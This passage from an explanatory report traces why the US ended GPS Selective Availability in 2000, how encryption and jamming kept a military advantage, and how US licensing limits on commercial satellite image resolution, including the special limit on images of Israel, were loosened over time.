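| An international radio conference | An official said it was not the motive | Not named |

### Regional denial and the timing

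Regional denial means blocking GPS in a chosen area while it works normally elsewhere. Money told reporters that the United States would not turn off SA until it could do this, and that the final convincing test came just before the February report. The 1996 directive had allowed six more years, but the Pentagon had its replacement for SA sooner. When a reporter asked whether the approaching end of Clinton's presidency had hurried the decision, Money again cited the test.

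This is the best-supported explanation of why SA ended in 2000 rather than, say, 2005. The documents agree on it, and the dates fit. But Money refused to explain how the denial worked or how large an area it could cover, so the public had to take the test result on trust. The new capability also explains only why the military could accept ending SA, not why the government wanted to end it.

The public reasons for ending Selective Availability (SA) were mostly civilian. Clinton's *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) cited transport safety, science and commerce. At the briefing, James Baker, head of the federal ocean and weather agency NOAA, said the industry had been very interested in better accuracy from basic receivers because it would help companies sell more of them. By 1995, civilian and commercial customers were already buying nine out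 of ten receivers, and the 1996 directive gave the Department of Transportation a share in managing GPS. Industry's wishes therefore help explain the commitment to end SA, but they don't explain the date, because they had been much the same for years.

In a secret memo in the same file, staff gave a reason that Clinton's statement only hinted at. They wrote that enemy weapons using GPS for targeting had not yet appeared as expected. They acknowledged that ending SA was "not risk-free", but every agency involved thought the risk acceptable.

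### Corrections and GLONASS

Differential GPS is the most obvious reason SA had lost its military value, and the 1995 review had made the point forcefully. Yet neither Clinton's statement nor the final secret memo mentions it as a reason for the decision. In an early draft of the memo, an editor seems to have crossed out a line saying that other methods gave very precise positions despite SA, but the scan is too poor to be certain. The government has also kept nearly all of Cohen's recommendation secret, so his full reasons for finding SA of little use are unknown.

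It is still reasonable to infer that corrections weakened the case for keeping SA. A restriction that any capable enemy can bypass has little military value, and the reviewers had told the Pentagon so. But corrections did not force the government to end SA, which stayed on for five years after they were already widespread in 1995.

The evidence that GLONASS was a cause is weaker. The 1995 review listed it as one reason SA was losing its effect, but this relied partly on the expectation that Russia would soon complete the system. Neither the final memo nor Clinton's statement mentions GLONASS.

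### Galileo

The European Union had started the Galileo programme in 1999. At the briefing, a reporter asked whether systems developed by others had helped prompt the decision. Baker replied that whether other countries built new systems was "not really a driver". Three days earlier, the secret memo to Clinton had said that a decision now might influence the Europeans, who were still considering whether to go ahead, and that "We hope to discourage Galileo's development".

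Baker's answer was therefore incomplete at best. He may not have seen the memo, but Lane, one of the two officials who sent it, was at the same briefing. But Galileo was not the main reason given in the memo. It is listed after the military assessment and the civilian benefits, and the wording is tentative. The aim of discouraging rival systems was also older than Galileo, since it was part of why the 1995 reviewers had wanted to end SA.

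The decision failed to stop Galileo. Europe had earlier explored taking part in GPS or creating an international system, and Weeden writes that the United States blocked both. American attempts to talk the Europeans out of an independent system then strengthened support for it. Ending SA removed the complaint about accuracy, but Europeans could still object that the US military controlled the satellites and could now block the signal in a chosen region.

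Aviation Today reported two other theories about the timing. One was that the announcement would help Vice President Al Gore's presidential campaign, but the memo offers no support for this. The other was that it would help American negotiators at the World Radiocommunication Conference, which opened in Istanbul a week later. The United States was seeking a frequency there for a new civilian GPS signal, according to the *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*. Money said that the conference might welcome the decision but was not the motive. The White House could have waited, because the Pentagon's annual assessment was not due until October. The conference may have been a reason not to wait, though there is no document in the file to support this.

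### From zero to permanent removal

In 2000 the government stopped using SA but kept the ability to restart it. Clinton ordered the Pentagon to do nothing that would prevent SA "from being reactivated in the future". According to the memo, the government kept the capability because removing it would be costly and because SA might be useful if an unexpected threat emerged quickly. Setting SA to zero instead was essentially a software change and cost very little.

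The government said publicly that it did not intend to use SA again, which was consistent with this order, but a later president could have changed course. The Air Force then planned to include SA in GPS III, its next generation of satellites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ditch Selective Degradation* reported that a government advisory board objected to the plan, saying it caused international mistrust of GPS.

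In September 2007 the government announced that it would buy its future GPS III satellites without SA. The official web page *Selective Availability* says that this would make the decision of 2000 permanent and remove an uncertainty that had worried civilian users. The change would reach orbit only as new satellites replaced old ones. The 1995 reviewers had wanted SA ended permanently by about 1998.

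### What encryption still reserved

Clinton's order also required the Pentagon to keep Anti-Spoof, the encryption behind the Precise Positioning Service, running on every satellite. Anti-Spoof replaces the published military code, the P-code, with a secret version called the Y-code, as the National Academies explain.

Encryption protects military users from spoofing, in which an attacker transmits false GPS signals. Anyone who knows a satellite's code can imitate the satellite. If the imitation is convincing, the receiver calculates a false position and may give no warning. An attacker without the keys cannot generate the Y-code, so the military signal is hard to imitate. Civilian receivers are much easier to deceive because the civilian code is public.

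Encryption also lets American forces deny GPS to an enemy in one region, because it leaves the enemy dependent on the civilian code. In 2000 the satellites broadcast that code on one frequency, which American forces could jam while using the Y-code on the other. This is why the National Research Council wanted to keep Anti-Spoof while ending SA, even though encryption made some civilian surveying and scientific work more expensive.

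### How jamming changed the advantage

Jamming means transmitting radio noise strong enough to drown out the satellites' signals. Unlike SA, it affects only a local area. Over open ground, a jammer's power falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver 100 kilometres away gets a hundredth of the interference it would get at 10 kilometres. Hills and the curve of the Earth limit the range further. When asked about a conflict in the Balkans, Money said users in Berlin, Frankfurt or Athens would have no problem.

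The same relationship shows the value of a receiver that is more resistant to jamming. If a jammer disables ordinary receivers within 50 kilometres, a receiver that tolerates 100 times as much interference would fail only within 5 kilometres, because the square root of 100 is 10. The affected area would shrink from about 7,900 square kilometres to about 79.

The 1995 review recommended several ways to help military receivers withstand jamming. One was an antenna that becomes less sensitive in the direction of a jammer. Another was combining GPS with an inertial navigation system, which tracks a vehicle's movements with its own sensors and can keep working for a time without a signal. Neither requires making the civilian signal less accurate in peacetime.

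Military receivers were therefore more accurate than civilian ones every day and everywhere while SA was on, but after 2000 their advantage mattered most when someone interfered with the signal.

### M-code and the dispute with Europe

M-code is a newer encrypted military signal that serves the same strategy. The older military code overlaps with the civilian code on one of the two frequencies, so jamming the civilian signal there also affects military receivers. The civilian signal is concentrated at the centre of the band, and M-code puts most of its power away from the centre. US forces can therefore jam the civilian signal in an area with less effect on their own navigation.

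Galileo threatened this arrangement. The Europeans planned an encrypted service for governments and proposed to put its signal directly on top of M-code. The United States could not then jam the European service without jamming its own, so Europe could promote Galileo as "jam-proof". Weeden is unsure whether this would have worked. The Pentagon took it seriously enough that in December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote to several European defence ministers asking for help. Some agreed with him, but they did not control Galileo's design.

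The two sides settled the matter in 2004. Europe moved its encrypted signal so that it no longer directly overlapped with M-code, and both agreed to make their civilian signals work together. A phone can now use satellites from GPS, Galileo and other systems at once to find its position faster and more reliably. The separation also helped the military, because the different systems' civilian signals are close together in frequency, so one jammer can block many of them while leaving the military signals largely usable.

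This created a conflict of interest over protecting civilians. Weeden argues that the Pentagon had less reason to strengthen the civilian signal against attack because it wanted to be able to deny that signal to an enemy. As of September 2025, GPS's civilian signals still had no encryption or other protection against spoofing. A 2024 report by OpsGroup, an association of people in international flight operations, found that spoofing affected more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly around the Middle East, the Black Sea and Russia.

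US export controls also restrict sales of commercial receivers that use well-known methods of resisting jamming and spoofing. Separate controls have long covered receivers that can work at the speeds and altitudes of a missile.

Modernising GPS has taken much longer than the government expected. In 2000 it planned to launch the first satellite with the new civilian and military features in 2003. In September 2025, Weeden wrote that the civilian signal designed for safety-critical uses such as aviation was still not fully operational. It needed more GPS III satellites and a new ground control system, which the Space Force then expected by the end of that year. Another new civilian signal, meant to work better with foreign systems, was due in the late 2020s at the earliest.

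The reserved tier is also no longer the only source of better protection against jamming and spoofing. In July 2024, the government's advisory board on satellite navigation warned that Galileo and China's BeiDou now offered better protection than GPS, as well as more advanced services.

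## How did US licences limit the sharpness of commercial satellite images?

The US government controlled the accuracy of GPS directly, but it limited the sharpness of commercial satellite images through the operating licences of the private companies that produced them. It relaxed the limit in steps, from 3 metres in the first licence of 1993 to no general limit under rules that took effect in 2020.

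### Who issues the licence and who can object

The Outer Space Treaty requires governments to authorise and supervise what their private companies do in space. For imaging satellites, Congress gave this job to the Secretary of Commerce in the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, and the Secretary delegated it to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems*, 2020). A 1984 law had tried to privatise the government's own Landsat satellites but ran into difficulties, according to *Eyes Wide Open*, a Georgetown University policy brief (O'Connor and Curlee, 2024). The companies that later became GeoEye and DigitalGlobe both date from 1992.

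President Clinton added guidelines in March 1994 with Presidential Decision Directive 23. The directive covered licences for satellites that could take fairly sharp images, and requests to export satellites and sensitive technology, according to *U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Industry* (O'Connell, Baker and colleagues, 2001), a RAND Corporation study for the Commerce Department. Detailed regulations to carry out the Act and the directive took effect only on 30 August 2000, when Commerce had already been granting licences for more than seven years.

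Officials from several departments negotiated the conditions of each licence in private. NOAA acknowledged that, until 2020, only the government and existing licensees knew the conditions before they went into a new licence. The resolution limits are therefore best documented in the companies' announcements and filings. GeoEye's *Form 10-K* for 2009, its annual report to investors, lists the main conditions. The company had to control its satellites from inside the United States at all times. It needed approval for major contracts with foreigners, including any investment that gave a foreigner a seat on its board. It also had to accept shutter control, a general resolution limit, and a separate limit for images of Israel.

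Commerce signs the licence, but the Defense and State Departments help set its terms. Under the current rules, Commerce consults them when it decides how strictly to treat a new satellite. If either disagrees, it can ask Commerce to reconsider and then appeal to a committee of the departments involved. For the most advanced satellites, Defense and State also propose the security conditions. Commerce must check that each proposed condition is lawful and aim for the least restrictive version, but it has to accept the two departments' judgement of the risk as final. eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the government's online text of the rules, also includes a 2017 agreement on licensing that the Director of National Intelligence and the Interior Department joined. The intelligence agencies therefore take part, but only Defense and State have the formal right to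 object.

### From 10 metres to half a metre

The first limit came before the licences. By most accounts, a classified policy of the late 1970s kept American civilian satellites from collecting images finer than 10 metres. Landsat's best images in the 1980s had 30-metre pixels, so the limit had little effect at first. In 1986, France launched SPOT 1 and sold 10-metre black-and-white images. The Reagan administration dropped the limit in 1988 and encouraged American companies to match or beat foreign systems. In the early 1990s, Russian sellers began to offer images at about 2 metres, taken with cameras built for Soviet spy satellites.

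| Date | Sharpest black-and-white images a US company could sell | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|
| January 1993 | 3 m, in the first licence | The licensing law of 1992 |
| April 1994 | 1 m | The presidential directive of the month before |
| December 2000 | 0.5 m, with a 24-hour delay | A request from the company Space Imaging |
| June 2014 | Whatever existing satellites could take, down to 0.41 m | A request from DigitalGlobe, which cited foreign plans |
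| Early 2015 | 0.25 m | The same decision, timed to a new satellite |
| July 2020 | No general limit, but temporary ones for unmatched satellites | Foreign competition |
| July 2023 | The same, after 39 temporary conditions had ended | A three-year time limit |

The 3-metre licence of 1993 would not have let an American company match Russia's 2-metre images, but the 1-metre licence of 1994 allowed sharper ones, with four times as many pixels on the same object. Russian sales probably helped persuade the government that strict limits were pointless, but they don't fully explain the 1994 licence, because a 2-metre limit would have been enough to keep up.

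Space Imaging received the 1-metre licence and launched IKONOS, the first commercial satellite to reach that resolution, on 24 September 1999. In December 2000 the company received a half-metre licence, which it announced in *Leading Provider of Visual Earth Information Poised to be the World’s Only*. The National Security Council had approved the request, according to Aviation Week's *0.5-Meter Resolution*. Space Imaging told customers they would be able to see picnic tables, large farm animals and individual bushes, but not to recognise people.

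The new licence required Space Imaging to hold its half-metre images for 24 hours before releasing them, the military communications association AFCEA reported. O'Connor and Curlee describe a similar rule from 2006, under which companies had to wait a day before releasing images at 82 centimetres to anyone the US government had not approved. GeoEye later listed the same figure, 82 centimetres, as the finest resolution for IKONOS. A delay and a resolution limit protect different things. A day-old image is of little use for tracking a convoy, but it is nearly as good as a fresh one for studying a building.

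Both licences came years before the satellites that could use them. IKONOS was launched more than five years after it was licensed. Space Imaging planned to launch its half-metre satellite in 2004 but never did, and a competitor that became GeoEye bought the company's assets in January 2006. The first American satellite to sell half-metre images was DigitalGlobe's WorldView-1, launched in September 2007. Officials who set a limit therefore had to guess what foreign companies would be selling five or more years later. O'Connell and colleagues advised Commerce to base its decisions on such forecasts rather than on the foreign satellites already in orbit.

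The limits applied only to satellites, so American companies could photograph the same ground from aircraft without a NOAA licence. O'Connell and colleagues listed these aerial photography companies among the satellite industry's strongest competitors. Space Imaging used an aerial photograph of a Denver baseball stadium to show the press what half-metre imagery would look like. The restriction therefore mattered most where photographers could not fly, such as over a hostile country or a closed military area.

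### The two grades of GeoEye-1

GeoEye-1 was the first commercial satellite to collect images clearly sharper than its owner could sell to the public. It was launched on 6 September 2008 and began commercial operations in February 2009. The US government got its black-and-white images at 0.41 metres, while the public got them at 0.5. The licence also limited colour images, which the camera collected at 1.65 metres but GeoEye could sell at no better than 2. GeoEye's fact sheet includes an exception for chosen foreign governments that does not appear in the annual report.

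GeoEye made the public version by resampling, in which software lays a grid of half-metre squares over the original image and calculates each square's brightness from the original pixels around it. Buyers could not recover the lost detail from the finished image.

The limit removed a small amount of useful detail from public images. To show a repeating pattern, such as the ribs of a metal roof, an image needs at least two pixels for each repeat. A pattern that repeats every 0.9 metres needs pixels no wider than 0.45 metres, so it could barely be seen in the government's version of the image and could not be seen in the public one.

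Even this advantage disappeared when GeoEye-1 tilted to photograph places it did not pass directly over. The satellite was then farther from its target and viewed it at a slant, so each pixel covered more ground. The fact sheet gives the effect for a target at 40 degrees latitude, roughly that of Madrid or Beijing.

| Largest tilt allowed | Coarsest pixel | Average wait for another image |
|---|---|---|
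| 10 degrees | 0.42 m | 8.3 days |
| 28 degrees | 0.50 m | 2.8 days |
| 35 degrees | 0.59 m | 2.1 days |

At a tilt of 28 degrees, the original image was no sharper than the licence allowed, so the government and the public could get the same picture. To get nearly the full benefit of the reserved tier, the government had to wait about eight days on average for the satellite to pass almost overhead. In an emergency, it might well have preferred a tilted image that came sooner.

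The government had also helped to pay for the satellite. GeoEye-1 and its ground systems cost $480.8 million, including financing and launch insurance. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which supplies the armed forces with maps and imagery, agreed to contribute about $237 million. GeoEye finished for less than the contract's maximum and credited about $20 million of the NGA's contribution against later purchases. In 2009 the US government provided 67 percent of GeoEye's revenue, foreign customers, mostly governments, 27 percent, and North American companies 6 percent. The resolution limit therefore affected at most a third of the company's sales. GeoEye could tolerate the limit and had good reason to stay on good terms with its largest customer.

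GeoEye was nevertheless working to have the limit removed for competitive reasons, a company spokesman told The American Surveyor (*Eye In The Sky*, 2009). The limit changed in June 2014, more than five years after GeoEye-1 entered service. By then GeoEye had merged into DigitalGlobe, which became the first company to sell the satellite's images to the public at full sharpness.

Not every federal user seems to have had the sharper images in the meantime. The US Geological Survey (USGS) keeps an archive of commercial images that qualified federal users can get free, and it describes the GeoEye-1 images there as resampled to 0.5 metres.

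### Why sharpness could not stay secret

A telescope's sharpness depends on its mirror, its distance from the target and the wavelength of light. Light spreads slightly when it passes through an opening, so even a perfect telescope turns each point on the ground into a small disc. Two points merge into one if they are too close together. The smallest separation at which a telescope can still tell them apart is

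separation = 1.22 × wavelength × altitude ÷ mirror width

WorldView-3, the satellite DigitalGlobe launched in 2014, flies at about 617 kilometres and has a mirror about 1.1 metres wide. For green light with a wavelength of half a millionth of a metre, the formula gives

1.22 × 0.0000005 × 617,000 ÷ 1.1 = 0.34 metres

Slightly longer or shorter wavelengths move the answer by a few centimetres. The formula gives similar answers for other satellites of the same class.

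| Satellite | Altitude | Mirror width | Separation from the formula | Pixel width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoEye-1 (US) | 681 km | 1.1 m | 0.38 m | 0.41 m |
| WorldView-3 (US) | 617 km | 1.1 m | 0.34 m | 0.31 m |
| KOMPSAT-3A (South Korea) | 528 km | 0.8 m | 0.40 m | 0.54 m, or 0.40 m after processing |

The last two columns need not match, because the formula describes the blur from the telescope, while the pixel width depends on the detector behind it. A designer can make the pixels narrower than the blur, as in WorldView-3, but the extra pixels add less and less detail.

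Physicists have known this formula since the nineteenth century, and the United States could not keep any of the quantities in it to itself. Anyone can get sharper images by building a wider mirror or flying the satellite lower. KOMPSAT-3A has a smaller mirror than GeoEye-1 but flies 153 kilometres lower, so its optical limit is almost the same. A mirror 1.1 metres wide at 400 kilometres would have an optical limit of 0.22 metres, although a satellite that low meets more air resistance and captures less ground at once.

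The formula gives only the best possible result, which is hard to approach. The ground passes beneath GeoEye-1 at nearly 7 kilometres per second, so the camera crosses one 0.41-metre row of pixels in about 60 millionths of a second. The satellite must also point steadily enough not to smear a 0.41-metre detail, which from 681 kilometres away looks as small as a 2-centimetre coin does from 33 kilometres. These difficulties gave the United States a lead of several years over other countries, but not a permanent one, because a well-funded space programme can solve each of them. By 2020, NOAA counted more than 40 other countries with imaging systems in space.

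### How far ahead the spy satellites are

The same formula gives a rough idea of what American spy satellites can do. In 2012 the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates them, gave NASA two unused telescopes with mirrors 2.4 metres wide. At an altitude of about 390 kilometres, a mirror that size could distinguish points 10 centimetres apart, and at 250 kilometres, points 6 centimetres apart.

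This agrees with the usual public estimate of about 10 centimetres per pixel. In August 2019, President Trump posted a photograph of a damaged Iranian launch site. Outside analysts traced it to an American spy satellite and estimated the image's resolution at roughly 10 centimetres.

The American Surveyor mentioned the old rumour that spy satellites can read a licence plate. The letters on an American plate are about 7 centimetres tall, and reading them would require detail of about a centimetre. A satellite 250 kilometres away would need a mirror some 15 metres wide to capture that detail, and the plate would have to face the sky.

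If the government's best images have stayed at a resolution of about 10 centimetres, its lead over the commercial market has shrunk. A spy satellite would have collected about 100 pixels of the same patch of ground for each pixel from IKONOS in 1999, 25 for each pixel in the half-metre images of 2009, and about 10 for each pixel from WorldView-3. These ratios compare only sharpness. Spy satellites may also have better sensors for darkness or heat, and their operators never have to compete with paying customers for satellite time.

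### The move to 0.25 metres in 2014

DigitalGlobe asked Commerce for a looser limit in May 2013. Commerce normally had 120 days to answer such requests, but this one went through several departments and the White House and took about 13 months. Clark (2014) reported in *DigitalGlobe cleared to sell sharpest images to all buyers* that the approval took effect in two stages. DigitalGlobe could immediately sell the best images from its existing satellites. Six months after WorldView-3 began work, it could sell images as sharp as 0.25 metres in black and white and 1 metre in colour. WorldView-3 collected at 0.31 and 1.24 metres, so the new limit did not restrict it.

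DigitalGlobe argued that it was about to lose its lead. India was planning a satellite with a resolution of 25 centimetres, and Japan was designing one with a resolution better than 30 centimetres. DigitalGlobe's chief executive, Jeffrey Tarr, had called the old limit "outdated" and said it unreasonably constrained American companies. The company also expected sharper images to improve maps, town planning and disaster relief.

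But DigitalGlobe's competitors were further behind than their advertisements suggested. Its main foreign rival, Airbus, sold images from the French Pléiades satellites at 0.5 metres, which matched the American limit. The Pléiades cameras collected images at 0.7 metres, and Airbus used software to convert them to 0.5, which added pixels but no detail. GeoEye-1's public images were sharper at the same stated resolution because they had been reduced to 0.5 metres from 0.41.

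Foreign competition also arrived later than forecast. According to NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering Q2 2023* (2023), the sharpest foreign images on the open market in mid-2023 came from Airbus's Pléiades Neo satellites, at 30 centimetres. These satellites had entered operation in late 2021. India launched its 25-centimetre satellite, Cartosat-3, but NOAA did not count it as a commercial competitor because access to its images was "very constrained". DigitalGlobe could therefore sell sharper images than any foreign company for nearly seven years from early 2015.

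Foreign sellers had therefore not yet made the 0.5-metre limit useless when the White House dropped it. The government acted because of what it expected others to build and because it wanted to keep American companies ahead. Acting early made sense because satellites take years to plan, but it also gave up some exclusivity that the government could have kept.

The case for caution is harder to assess, because defence and intelligence officials made it mostly in private. NOAA conceded in 2020 that the early limits had largely protected national security, since American companies were often the only source of such images. A limit also gives officials time to cover equipment, move it indoors or change how they train before the public can see smaller objects. GeoEye-1 passed over any given area at about 10:30 in the morning, so people on the ground could plan around it, but such planning becomes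 harder as more satellites pass over at different times. A government also cannot recall an image once a company has sold it.

Industry tended to overstate how much the licences hurt it. O'Connell and colleagues found that regulation was a smaller threat to the young companies than technical failures, competition from aerial photographers and subsidised foreign satellites, or the need to sell useful information rather than raw pictures. But the study also found that slow, opaque licensing decisions put off investors. For a company that has to raise money years before launch, not knowing the limit may do as much harm as the limit itself.

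### The three tiers of 2020

In May 2018 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to review its licensing rules. A year later, the department proposed sorting satellites into low-risk and high-risk groups. Companies objected that nearly every commercial satellite would count as high-risk and that permanent rules would freeze the restrictions in place. Commerce then decided to sort satellites by whether buyers can already get the same data elsewhere, as several companies and its own advisory committee had suggested.

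The final rule took effect on 20 July 2020 and divides satellites into three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** buyers can already get substantially the same data from sources outside US licensing, such as foreign companies.
- **Tier 2:** buyers can get substantially the same data, but only from companies with US licences.
- **Tier 3:** nobody else offers substantially the same data.

A licence in the first tier carries only basic conditions, most of them required by law. Commerce reasoned that it could not prevent harm by restricting an American company if a foreign one would sell the same picture. Companies in the second and third tiers must also obey shutter-control orders and need permission to take detailed pictures of other satellites. In the third tier, Defense or State can ask for extra conditions, including limits on resolution.

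Each of these extra conditions expires within a year after the government first gets images showing what the satellite can do, unless Commerce extends it, which it may do twice, for up to a year each time. After three years, a condition can continue only if the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State personally asks. The conditions are meant to give the government time to adapt to a new kind of image, whereas the old rules tried to keep such images off the market indefinitely.

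A satellite can move to a less restrictive tier when foreign companies catch up, and Commerce can't move it back unless the satellite's operator asks to change its licence. Commerce must also decide on a complete application within 60 days, half the time the earlier law allowed.

In mid-2023, an application to sell black-and-white images at 0.30 metres, with ordinary coverage and frequency, would have belonged in the first tier, because such images were already on sale from the Pléiades Neo satellites. The same application at 0.20 metres would have belonged in the second tier if another American company sold similar images, or in the third if no other company did. The tier also depends on the colours a satellite records, how often it returns to the same place, what time of day it passes and whether it can take video. A satellite with unremarkable resolution could still be in the strictest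 tier if it returned unusually often.

The test is whether one product is a market substitute for another, and the data must be "readily and consistently obtainable" by someone other than a government. Cartosat-3 did not count because its data did not meet that requirement. A weakness of the test is that a hostile government with its own satellite can use sharp images whether or not it sells them. The tiers measure what a buyer on the open market can get, so they are a good guide to what a small state or an armed group can see, but a poor guide to what China or Russia can see.

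Commerce supported the change by pointing to the market's growth. In 2006 there were 25 American licences and roughly 29 foreign systems. By 2020 there were 73 American licences, and more than 250 further foreign systems had entered service or were planned. Commerce also argued that if limits were relaxed only after foreign competitors caught up, American companies would be "no better than tied for first place". It added that strict rules had "arguably" led some operators to set up abroad.

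By mid-2023, NOAA had placed 74 licences in the first tier, 1 in the second and 22 in the third. About three quarters of American systems therefore had equivalents outside US control. The second tier was nearly empty because an American company with a capability that foreign sellers lacked was usually the only company in the world offering it.

### Radar and the changes of 2023

Radar satellites show most clearly how the temporary conditions worked. They send radio pulses to the ground and build an image from the echoes, so they can see at night and through cloud. The technique, synthetic aperture radar, combines echoes from many points along the satellite's path as though one very long antenna had received them. Its sharpness therefore does not depend on a mirror. Along the radar's line of sight, it depends on the range of radio frequencies in the pulse:

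resolution = speed of light ÷ (2 × range of frequencies)

A radar pulse that spans 600 megahertz gives a resolution of 0.25 metres, and about 940 megahertz gives 0.16 metres. Most of the sharpest commercial radars use the X-band, which is about 1,200 megahertz wide and would allow a resolution of 0.125 metres. As with cameras, other countries can use the formula to design their own.

Before the 2020 rule, Commerce limited American radar companies to images no sharper than 0.5 metres, while some foreign competitors sold images at 0.24 metres. The rule still left some limits in place. Breaking Defense reported that the Defense Department insisted on a new cap for radar satellites in the third tier, and according to SpaceNews the cap for the American company Umbra was 0.25 metres. Umbra could therefore roughly match its foreign competitors but not beat them, an outcome Commerce had criticised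 when it announced the rule.

The cap lasted three years. On 19 July 2023, the first set of temporary conditions reached its time limit, and NOAA removed 39 of them, including all those that then applied to X-band radar. The Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* reports that certain kinds of imaging that had been restricted worldwide became legal over more than 99 percent of the Earth's surface. Within three weeks, Umbra announced that it would sell images at 16 centimetres, the sharpest its satellites could take, which put nearly two and a half times as many pixels on an object as the old limit did.

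A single resolution figure can be misleading when comparing radar images, because a radar may be much sharper in one direction than the other. The Finnish company ICEYE offered images with a resolution of 0.5 metres along the line of sight and 0.05 metres along the satellite's path. NOAA now compares radars by how much information they collect per square metre, and treats two systems as comparable if their figures are within 25 percent of each other.

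NOAA kept a small number of the temporary conditions at the Secretary of Defense's request, and the Secretary must justify them again each year. The announcement did not list them, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what imagery the operators of the most advanced American satellites still may not sell, much as before 2020.

### The rules in 2026

The three tiers were still in force in August 2026, and the standard licence conditions in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations contained no general limit on resolution. A company with a first-tier licence may sell images as sharp as its satellite can take. A company with a new and unmatched satellite may face a temporary resolution limit, which the Defense Department or State Department has to justify.

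O'Connor and Curlee recommend keeping this system. Commercial images have become useful to the government, which can show them to allies and the public without revealing what its own satellites can do. The two also suggest that officials consider controls on images of particular places, to protect American forces and their partners during a conflict. Such controls would leave images of everywhere else as sharp as before.

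One such limit already exists. Every American licence, in all three tiers, still includes the Kyl-Bingaman limit on images of Israel.

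## Why did images of Israel have their own limit, and what changed it?

The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, section 1064 of Public Law 104-201, lets federal agencies license images of Israel only if they are "no more detailed or precise" than those "available from commercial sources". It sets no specific resolution. Regulators take "commercial sources" to mean foreign ones, so American companies can't sell more detailed images of Israel than foreign companies do. Since 2020, resolution limits elsewhere have usually been temporary, but before an American company can sell more detailed images of Israel, a foreign competitor has to sell them and the Commerce Department has to confirm that it does. In the 2010s that confirmation took about eight years.

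### How the law came about

*Higher resolution satellite imagery of Israel and Palestine* (2018), by the Oxford archaeologists Zerbini and Fradley, traces the dispute to 1992, when the United Arab Emirates applied to buy an imaging satellite from the American firm Litton/Itek. The State Department refused, reportedly in part because of Israeli pressure.

In 1994 Eyeglass, the company that later became GeoEye, planned a satellite with 1-metre resolution and a ground station in Riyadh, which would have let Saudi Arabia see the whole Middle East, including Israel. Senators wrote to the Commerce Secretary with concerns about Israel's intelligence edge, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Saudi's Satellite Data Not For Military Use*. Saudi officials said they did not intend to use the images for military purposes. Jeff Bingaman led the protest in the Senate and Jon Kyl in the House.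 In May 1995 Eyeglass pledged that its satellites would not cover Israel.

By then President Clinton had ordered the release of more than 860,000 spy-satellite photographs taken between 1960 and 1972. On 25 June 1996 Israel's most-read newspaper, Yediot Aharonot, printed one of them, a 1971 picture of the Dimona nuclear reactor, on its front page. Kyl, by now a senator, introduced the amendment the next day and presented it as a response to the declassification. The 25-year-old photograph could not show what Israel's army was doing in 1996, but it still showed where the reactor was.

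The Senate adopted the amendment by voice vote, as Aviation Week's *Senate provision stops sale of high resolution imagery of Israel* reported. Negotiators from the two chambers then weakened it, according to Aviation Week's *Conferees water down provision on sale of spy-quality imagery*. Al-Shabaka recounts that Israeli officials had reportedly been asking the Clinton administration for a limit of 3 metres, but the final text tied the limit to what foreign companies sold. Unlike a fixed figure, that limit should loosen as foreign companies improve, without anyone having to change it.

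### Why the figure was 2 metres

NOAA at first judged a 1-metre limit acceptable, because in November 1996 American officials treated Russia's 2-metre film images as equal in quality to 1-metre digital ones. In July 1998 the State and Commerce Departments reversed this and set the limit at 2 metres, after finding no "readily and reliably available" commercial images at 1 metre.

IKONOS was still 14 months from launch, so no American company was yet selling the images that the ruling restricted. Images at 2 metres could still reveal a tank, while 1-metre images could show something as small as a rifle box, according to Photonics Media's *US Halts Satellite Images of Israel* (1998). The claim about the box is generous, because an object a metre long would fill about one pixel.

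Companies could photograph Israel at full sharpness but had to reduce the images to 2-metre resolution before distributing them, according to the minutes of ACCRES (2017), the committee that advises NOAA on satellite licensing. In October 1998, when the Senate was relaxing companies' duty to report agreements with foreign countries, Kyl asked John McCain to confirm that they would still have to report any agreement that allowed imaging of Israel. McCain confirmed this in an exchange recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Commercial Space Act of 1998* (1998).

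### Why it stayed there

The 2006 licensing rules set a stricter test than "available", the word Congress had used. They counted foreign images of Israel only if buyers could get them "readily and consistently" and "in sufficient quantities". The rules also called for a review at least once a year, with the findings published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Zerbini and Fradley searched for these findings but found only a brief mention of a 2007 review that had left the limit unchanged.

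Few people had both the means and a reason to press for a change. The two archaeologists suggest that American companies would earn little by raising the issue and risked a reaction from the administration, and that NOAA lacked the money to monitor a fast-growing market. DigitalGlobe did campaign against the worldwide limit, but its success widened the gap between that limit and the one for Israel. From early 2015, American companies could sell images at 0.25 metres elsewhere but only 2 metres over Israel, so images of other places could have 64 times as many pixels for the same area.

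A foreign satellite that could take sharp images would not change the limit unless someone sold those images. In 2011 newspapers discussed whether Turkey's new military satellite, Göktürk-2, would expose Israel to view, and one blog suggested that it would free American companies to sell equally sharp images. But Turkey was not going to sell the satellite's images.

### The archaeologists' evidence

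Zerbini and Fradley worked for EAMENA, a project that uses satellite images to survey endangered archaeological sites across the Middle East and North Africa. In early 2017 they looked for foreign satellites that took images sharper than 2 metres, mapped how much of Israel, Gaza and the West Bank each operator had already photographed, and asked retailers for images. Fradley (2020) says in *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant* that they gathered the main evidence in only two weeks.

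| Satellites | Based in | First launch | Pixel width as collected | Pixel width as sold | Share of Israel in the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pléiades (Airbus) | France | December 2011 | 0.7 m | 0.5 m | All |
| Kompsat-3 | South Korea | 2012 | 0.7 m | 0.5 m | All |
| Deimos-2 | Spain | June 2014 | 1 m | 0.75 m | 26% |
| Kompsat-3A | South Korea | March 2015 | 0.55 m | 0.4 m | 6% |
| TripleSat | Britain and China | July 2015 | 1 m | 0.8 m | Nearly all |

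Airbus and the other operators all used software to reach the pixel widths they advertised, but the archaeologists' case does not depend on that software. Even before this processing, a Pléiades image had about eight pixels for every one in an American image of Israel.

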